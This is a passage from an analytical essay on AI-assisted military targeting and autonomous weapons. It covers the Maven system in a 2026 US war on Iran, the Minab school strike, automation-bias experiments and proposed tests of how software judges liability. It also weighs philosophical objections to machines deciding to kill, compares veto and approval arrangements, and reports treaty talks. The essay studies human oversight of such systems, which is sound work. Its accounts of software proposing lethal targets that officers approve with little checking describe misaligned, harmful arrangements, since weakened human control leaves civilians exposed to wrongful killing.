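In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States used software to find targets on a much larger scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

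Maven combined satellite images, drone footage, radar signals and intercepted communications. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report in which sources said that Maven, working with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If these accounts are accurate, software had a part in nearly every step of lawful targeting described in this report, though it mostly assessed places rather than people.

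Admiral Charles Cooper, who commanded the US forces, said in remarks reported by DefenseScoop that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The people involved include a specialist who matches targets with weapons and a lawyer who advises the commander (Defense One, 2026). But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people work at once, and they may have checked some targets before the war, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone rushed. Even so, spending a careful hour on each target that day would have taken 1,000 working hours.

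On the first day, 28 February, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The school building had once been part of the military base next to it. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US inquiry found that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

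A US news report from September, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says that satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the Iranian primary school that was later hit. American analysts recorded this in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database. The report also says that some officers relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

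The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to check the old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". In the other account, officers waited for a warning that never came. Both may be true of different officers or different software. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and Maven's exact part in the strike remains unresolved, although Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site.

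An up-to-date record of the building might have saved the children in the school. Better moral reasoning in the software would not have saved them, because no theory of liability would count them as liable to harm.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Armies that use these systems usually respond to worries about errors by saying that a person approves each strike. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the ICRC, told Gault that people tend to trust such systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers often are.

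In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other, completely reliable instruments.

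Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, used a task closer to targeting. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images, and then a robot gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information. Participants still reversed their decision most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. No lives were at stake, and a trained officer might be harder to sway. But an officer with a quota of targets also has reasons to agree with the machine that the participants lacked.

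A reviewer may reject many recommendations without making the approved ones more accurate. Suppose software recommends 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. If a reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong names and 30% of the correct ones, he approves 70 wrong names and 630 correct ones, so 10% of the approved names are wrong, just as before. If he rejected 80% of the wrong names and 10% of the correct ones, he would approve 20 wrong names and 810 correct ones, and the share of wrong names would fall to about 2.4%. An army can therefore learn little from how often its officers overrule the software unless it knows how much more often they do so when the software is wrong.

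A military could test how well its officers catch errors by slipping files with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they reject. The officers would have to work at their usual speed without knowing which files were planted, and a safeguard would have to stop any strike on the people named in those files.

### What a test of liability would look like

None of these tests or reports measures whether a system can judge individual liability. Drinkall's labels applied to types of target, *ARMOR 2025* covers military law and ethics rules, and Lavender's 90% figure is about whether someone belongs to a group. The systems in Zaporizhzhia and Iran were mostly used to find objects and buildings. The chatbot studies of family quarrels are closer in one way, because the chatbots had to judge who was in the wrong, but no one's life was at stake in those quarrels.

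A better test would separate the moral judgment from the factual one. To test the moral judgment, testers would write cases that stipulate all the facts, then change one fact at a time. The table does this for the sleeping conscript whom the defenders are considering bombing. In the basic version, his army is the invader, he believes its story through no fault of his own, and only bombing will stop the attack he is about to join.

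| Version | Liable to be killed, on the culpability account | Liable to be killed, on McMahan's account | Lawful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | No | Yes | Yes |
| A team can safely capture him instead | No | No | Yes |
| He knows the war is unjust and volunteered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His army is the one defending itself justly | No | No | Yes |
| His mother tells the story, with the same facts | No | Yes | Yes |

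A model that answered "yes" every time would score 100% under the law, 60% under McMahan's account and 20% under the culpability account, so testers should report a separate score for each. The last row should never change an answer, but the fourth row often should. Testers would also give the model the same border clash twice, once from each army's point of view. They would repeat every case many times with slightly different wording and let the model answer that it is unsure.

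For the factual part, testers need people whose roles, beliefs and freedom to choose they already know. They could stage an exercise in a mock town where volunteers carry real phones and play assigned roles, such as a fighter, a cook who feeds the fighters, a baker who has bought a fighter's phone, and a conscript who has received false news about the war. The software would get the drone footage, messages and records that an army might have, and would have to work out each person's role, what he believed and how much choice he had. Fighters should be as rare in the town as they are where the army plans to use the software. Some human analysts would work on the same files without the software and others with its advice, so that the army could compare both groups with the software alone.

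Volunteers in a test know that nobody will shoot them for deserting, so a system that reads their messages correctly might still misread messages from a frightened man. Prisoners of war could provide a more realistic check. Researchers could give the software only the intelligence an army had on each prisoner before his capture, then compare its conclusions with his unit's records and with what he and his comrades said later. But prisoners have a reason to say they were forced to fight, and men who surrender may differ from those who don't. The check would also miss everyone the army had already killed, including the people about whom a mistake would have mattered most.

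## Whether a machine that judges accurately should still not decide

Suppose an autonomous drone has passed every test an army can devise, and wrongly kills far fewer people than soldiers would in its place. It finds a gunner who volunteered for a war he knows to be unjust and who is about to shell a village. Only killing him would stop him, and nobody else is near the gun. He is liable to be killed on all the rival accounts of liability, and the law permits the defenders to attack him. The drone judges this correctly and kills him with a missile, though no person has selected him as a target. A pilot would have fired the same missile, but some philosophers think the drone's attack is still wrong.

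Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, contrasts two traditions of thought about permissible killing. In agent-centred views, which derive from Thomas Aquinas, permissibility depends on the intentions of whoever uses force, while in target-centred views it depends on whether the person attacked is liable. McMahan's account is target-centred, and it seems to leave the gunner no grounds for complaint. He lost his right not to be killed as a means of stopping the shelling, and the drone killed him for that purpose. Anyone who thinks the attack was wrong must either identify a right he kept or give a reason that doesn't depend on his having been wronged.

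### Respect

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier can satisfy this principle while killing, because by checking that an enemy is a combatant, he acknowledges that the man might have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship and thinks it is missing when a weapon chooses its own target, because nobody decides that this particular man should die.

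Sparrow acknowledges a difficulty with this. If the drone is only a tool, the relationship is between the gunner and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know whom the drone will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away seldom knows either. When a soldier lays a landmine, it may not even be settled yet who will step on it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with the drone. Sparrow replies that the more people praise a weapon's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out an officer's intention. But he concedes that at least some autonomous weapons under development will probably have no agency.

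Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. What counts as desecrating a corpse depends partly on what a society regards as disrespectful, but desecration is still a serious wrong, even though the dead person can't suffer from it. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes it to show a shared belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and he thinks this belief is enough to justify trying to ban such weapons.

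This gives the gunner a possible complaint, and even a view centred on the target can allow it. Someone liable to death is not thereby liable to a week of agony, so he may not be liable to a degrading death either. But the complaint lasts only as long as people find such a death degrading, and Leveringhaus warns that disgust is a notoriously unreliable guide to ethics. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, add that poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, which an accurate drone does not. They also point out that soldiers facing such a drone can be more confident of being spared if they surrender. If the gunner would rather face the drone than a frightened 19-year-old who might not notice his raised hands, it is hard to maintain that using the drone insults him.

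### The contract between combatants

Skerker and colleagues think that Sparrow is right to worry about a machine's inability to recognise its target's humanity, but that he has not found out why it matters. They explain it by a contract between soldiers on opposing sides, which rests on the duty to support just institutions that Skerker uses to defend combatant equality. Their argument can be set out in steps:

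1. By accepting their role, volunteer soldiers cede to enemy soldiers their right not to be attacked, and gain the same permission in return.
2. A person can cede this right only to someone who can bear duties, because a permission to harm others requires judgment about when to use it.
3. Bearing duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life, and this comes from having a life of one's own to lose and projects of one's own to care about.
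4. A machine has neither, so soldiers can't cede the right to it.
5. An officer can't pass on a permission to something that is incapable of holding it.
6. Therefore an officer who sends an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if it kills only combatants.

They compare the officer to an accountant who may read a client's financial documents but may not send them to another firm. An army of trained dogs would wrong its enemies in the same way as an army of robots. A submarine missile officer would not wrong them in this way, even though he never sees the people he kills, because he chose the target and can understand what he is doing.

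The gunner can now complain that he agreed to let enemy soldiers try to kill him, but the officer sent a machine instead. This complaint depends on combatant equality. If McMahan is right, the gunner lost his right not to be killed because he is responsible for an unjust threat, whatever he agreed to. On McMahan's view, soldiers defending their country gave up no rights to the invaders, who wrong them just as much by attacking in person as by sending a drone.

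Someone who rejects equality would have to rebuild the argument so that people are liable only towards moral agents. Ferzan's view offers a starting point, because she thinks an aggressor loses his claims only towards people who know that they must use defensive force. A drone arguably knows nothing, but the officer who launched it to protect the village may know enough. If so, whether the aggressor has lost his claims depends on whether the defender is the officer or the drone.

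Skerker and colleagues consider the same problem as a dilemma. If the weapon is simple, it is the officer's tool, and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers can cede their rights to it. Skerker and colleagues accept the first claim but argue against the second that a machine could follow the rules better than soldiers do merely by seeing more clearly and reacting faster, without any moral judgment.

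That answer is reasonable, but it oddly implies that improving a weapon's discrimination could turn a permissible killing of a combatant into a wrongful one. A mine that kills whoever steps on it is too simple a tool to breach the contract, though there are other reasons to object to it, while a drone that spares the wounded and the surrendering may be sophisticated enough to breach it.

The argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. It covers volunteers, and Skerker and colleagues leave the more complicated case for including conscripts, who make up much of many armies, to other work. They also don't try to prove combatant equality here. They aim to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they take no position on whether this objection outweighs the lives that robots might save. One of the three authors doesn't share the feeling that being killed by a robot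 is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without beliefs and desires can't kill for the right reasons, even if it makes no mistakes. On the most plausible views, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness. Skerker and colleagues trace the background of this objection to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about the state of a soldier's will when he killed.

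This view centres on the agent, and it is hard to turn into a complaint the gunner could make. Suppose the pilot knows that the gunner's shelling will destroy the village unless it is stopped, but kills him out of hatred for his nation. Most people would think badly of the pilot, but few would say he had wronged the gunner. If killing the gunner for a bad reason doesn't wrong him, killing him for no reason at all can hardly do so.

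Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the objection, acknowledge that it can also favour machines, because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, this inability would be a reason to welcome robots. They try to rescue the objection by saying that a soldier needs only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. A spiteful soldier has that capacity, so his enemies can cede their rights to him. But the objection then depends on the contract again, and so on combatant equality.

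Leveringhaus has argued that if a machine replaces the person at the point of attack, people can no longer revise a decision to kill. A pilot who sees a young conscript asleep may decide not to fire, although the boy is a lawful target and, on McMahan's account, a liable one. The conscript has no right to this mercy, so he has no complaint if he doesn't get it, but something valuable is lost if nobody can offer it. The value is much smaller in the gunner's case, because the villagers would be harmed if the pilot held fire. Leveringhaus doesn't think the argument is enough to show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant. He is more concerned that current ones are unpredictable.

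### The responsibility gap

In an earlier article, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Simpson and Müller present his argument as a trilemma about whom to put on trial. The designers built a system that learns, so they could not predict what it would do. The commander didn't order the attack. The machine can't be punished, and if it ever could be, its life would probably have moral value too, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would have no moral advantage. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that an army may not fight in ways likely to produce such killings.

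The lack of anyone to hold responsible is not an objection to killing the gunner, because no crime was committed against him. Leveringhaus points out that on a view centred on the target, an agent who could not be held responsible might still be permitted to kill someone who is liable. The objection applies when the people harmed are not liable, such as the surrendering soldiers or the baker who bought a fighter's phone. A machine that errs less than people do will still sometimes err, so the objection still holds, but only for the victims of those errors.

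Simpson and Müller deny that there is a responsibility gap even for machines that come close to being responsible agents. They compare such a machine to the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. The children may come close to this too, but that doesn't excuse Joseph Kony, the leader who armed them. Likewise, someone who lets a learner drive unsupervised is responsible if the learner crashes. Leveringhaus similarly holds officers responsible when they deploy a weapon knowing that it may do something unforeseen. He adds that states can take responsibility when individuals don't. The United States, for example, compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, acting outside the chain of command, left his base and went on a shooting rampage.

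Simpson and Müller accept a narrower gap in responsibility. Suppose the regulators set the right tolerance level, the engineers built the drone to meet it, and the commander used it only in the conditions it was designed for. If the drone still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a once-in-300-years rain brings down a well-built bridge. The civilian was still not liable to be killed, and someone may owe her family compensation. A careful soldier's honest mistake leaves the same gap, so the gap is not an objection to machines in particular.

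The practical danger is that each of the many people involved can shift responsibility to someone else, as Palantir did when it said it was not responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. A government could reduce this danger by deciding before a war who is responsible for each kind of failure.

### The case for permitting it

Simpson and Müller think that armies may sometimes use autonomous weapons, because liable combatants have no complaint about being killed, and civilians have none if the weapons put them at less risk than human soldiers would and keep that risk as low as is feasible. One objection is that the army's own soldiers gain more safety than enemy civilians do. Simpson and Müller answer with another policy for the 20 million people in Lenman's example, which eliminates the risk of death for half of them and halves it for the rest. Cutting everyone's risk to a quarter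 would be fairer and would save as many lives, but if that isn't possible, they think it would be perverse to reject a policy that makes everyone safer.

Sparrow rejects this way of setting the standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow also isn't persuaded by the suggestion that civilians might prefer robots to badly trained troops, because the army offering them this choice is the one threatening them. Simpson and Müller's argument doesn't require the civilians' actual consent, but it does assume that robots should be compared with human soldiers fighting the same war. That comparison is right if the war would have happened anyway. Sparrow thinks that governments will go to war more readily when they don't have to lose their own soldiers. If so, some of the civilians whom robots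 kill would otherwise have been at peace, and the comparison with human soldiers doesn't apply to them.

### Who does which part of the work

An army can use a machine without letting it decide. Leveringhaus distinguishes three arrangements by what the operator does. An operator "in the loop" decides in real time to use force. An operator "on the loop" stands by and can override the weapon. "Out of the loop" means there is no operator after launch. The table instead sorts the arrangements by what the machine does.

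| The machine's role | What its mistake can cause | How the four objections apply |
|---|---|---|
| May only veto an attack that a person has ordered | A permissible attack doesn't happen | A person chose the target, so only the responsibility gap applies, and only to harm that the attack would have prevented |
| May only flag doubt | An officer calls off a permissible attack, or takes the absence of a flag as reassurance | Barely at all, because the officer still decides |
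| Proposes targets | Someone who is not liable dies if the officer approves | More strongly the less the officer thinks about each target |
| Decides | Someone who is not liable dies | All four apply |

A mistaken authorisation leads the army to kill the baker, while a mistaken veto leaves the gunner alive to kill the villagers. If the constraint against harming people is stronger than the constraint against letting them come to harm, the army has more reason to avoid the first mistake. It can also often correct a mistaken veto by sending another drone to look again, but it cannot reverse the baker's death.

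But a veto can also do harm. If the gunner fires before the second drone arrives, the villagers die, just as the baker would have. They may also have a stronger complaint than people whom nobody tried to save, because a program stopped a pilot who was ready to save them. Preventing a rescue seems worse than failing to attempt one. If a program locked a soldier's rifle while an attacker was running at her, it would be hard to defend that as mere caution.

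An example shows how the two mistakes trade off. Suppose there are 1,000 people in an area and 500 of them are liable to attack. Soldiers would wrongly select 10% of those who are not liable, and the program only 2%. Each would miss 10% of those who are. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | People killed who are not liable | Liable people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers decide alone | 50 | 50 |
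| Program decides alone | 10 | 50 |
| Soldiers decide, program may veto | 1 | 95 |

The program alone does much better than the soldiers alone, which is the humanitarian case for letting it decide. However, its accuracy is also a reason to keep the soldiers' judgment and let them attack only when the program agrees. Compared with the program alone, this arrangement spares nine more people who are not liable and misses 45 more who are. It is therefore better if a wrongful killing is more than five times as bad as a missed attacker, as it would be under Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. If each missed attacker were likely to kill several villagers, the program alone could be better.

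The advantage disappears if the soldiers stop judging for themselves. If they order an attack on everyone and rely on the program to rule out the wrong targets, the results are the same as if the program decided alone, and the absence of an objection becomes an authorisation. People's tendency to trust such systems makes this a serious risk. The army could require officers to record their decision, with reasons, before they see the program's answer.

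What happens when nobody acts also matters. If the operator is "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless she stops it, so someone may die because she looked away. If the machine holds the veto, no attack happens until a person orders one. A program that could block an order to *cancel* a strike would in effect be deciding to kill, even if its makers called that power a veto.

Flagging doubt prevents fewer permissible attacks than a veto, but it saves people only if officers act on the warning. According to one account of the Minab strike, officials ignored repeated warnings that their intelligence was old. A veto would have stopped them until somebody checked the building. Commanders will want to be able to override a veto in an emergency, but if overriding it is too easy, they can disregard it as easily as a flag.

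An army also could not make its veto enforce every moral condition on killing, because an unjust invader would switch off a program that applied McMahan's criterion. Both sides are more likely to keep a veto that enforces the law's protection of civilians.

### The treaty debate

Campaigners for a ban don't have to accept all four arguments, and the public debate is mostly about human control and the danger to civilians. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states held a Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN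 secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting these negotiations.

The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument, on which a group of government experts will report in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's finding that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can prevent any agreement. Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with some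 binding parts and some non-binding ones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for binding rules within a year, and it said it regretted that the conference had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned before the conference that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

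Julien Thoeni, who chaired the convention's meeting, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The outcome commits members to work on an instrument by a set date, but any member can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be optional. Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to consider a separate process that doesn't need everyone's agreement. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines used such a process in the 1990s, and the resulting treaty doesn't bind the countries that refused to join.

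Supporters of a treaty also have to decide what it should forbid. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, urges a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people. Such a ban fits the arguments from respect and from the contract, which concern a machine's choice of a human target, and it would still allow machines that shoot down missiles. But it might not cover the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently looking for propane tanks. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender either, because an officer approved each name, however quickly.
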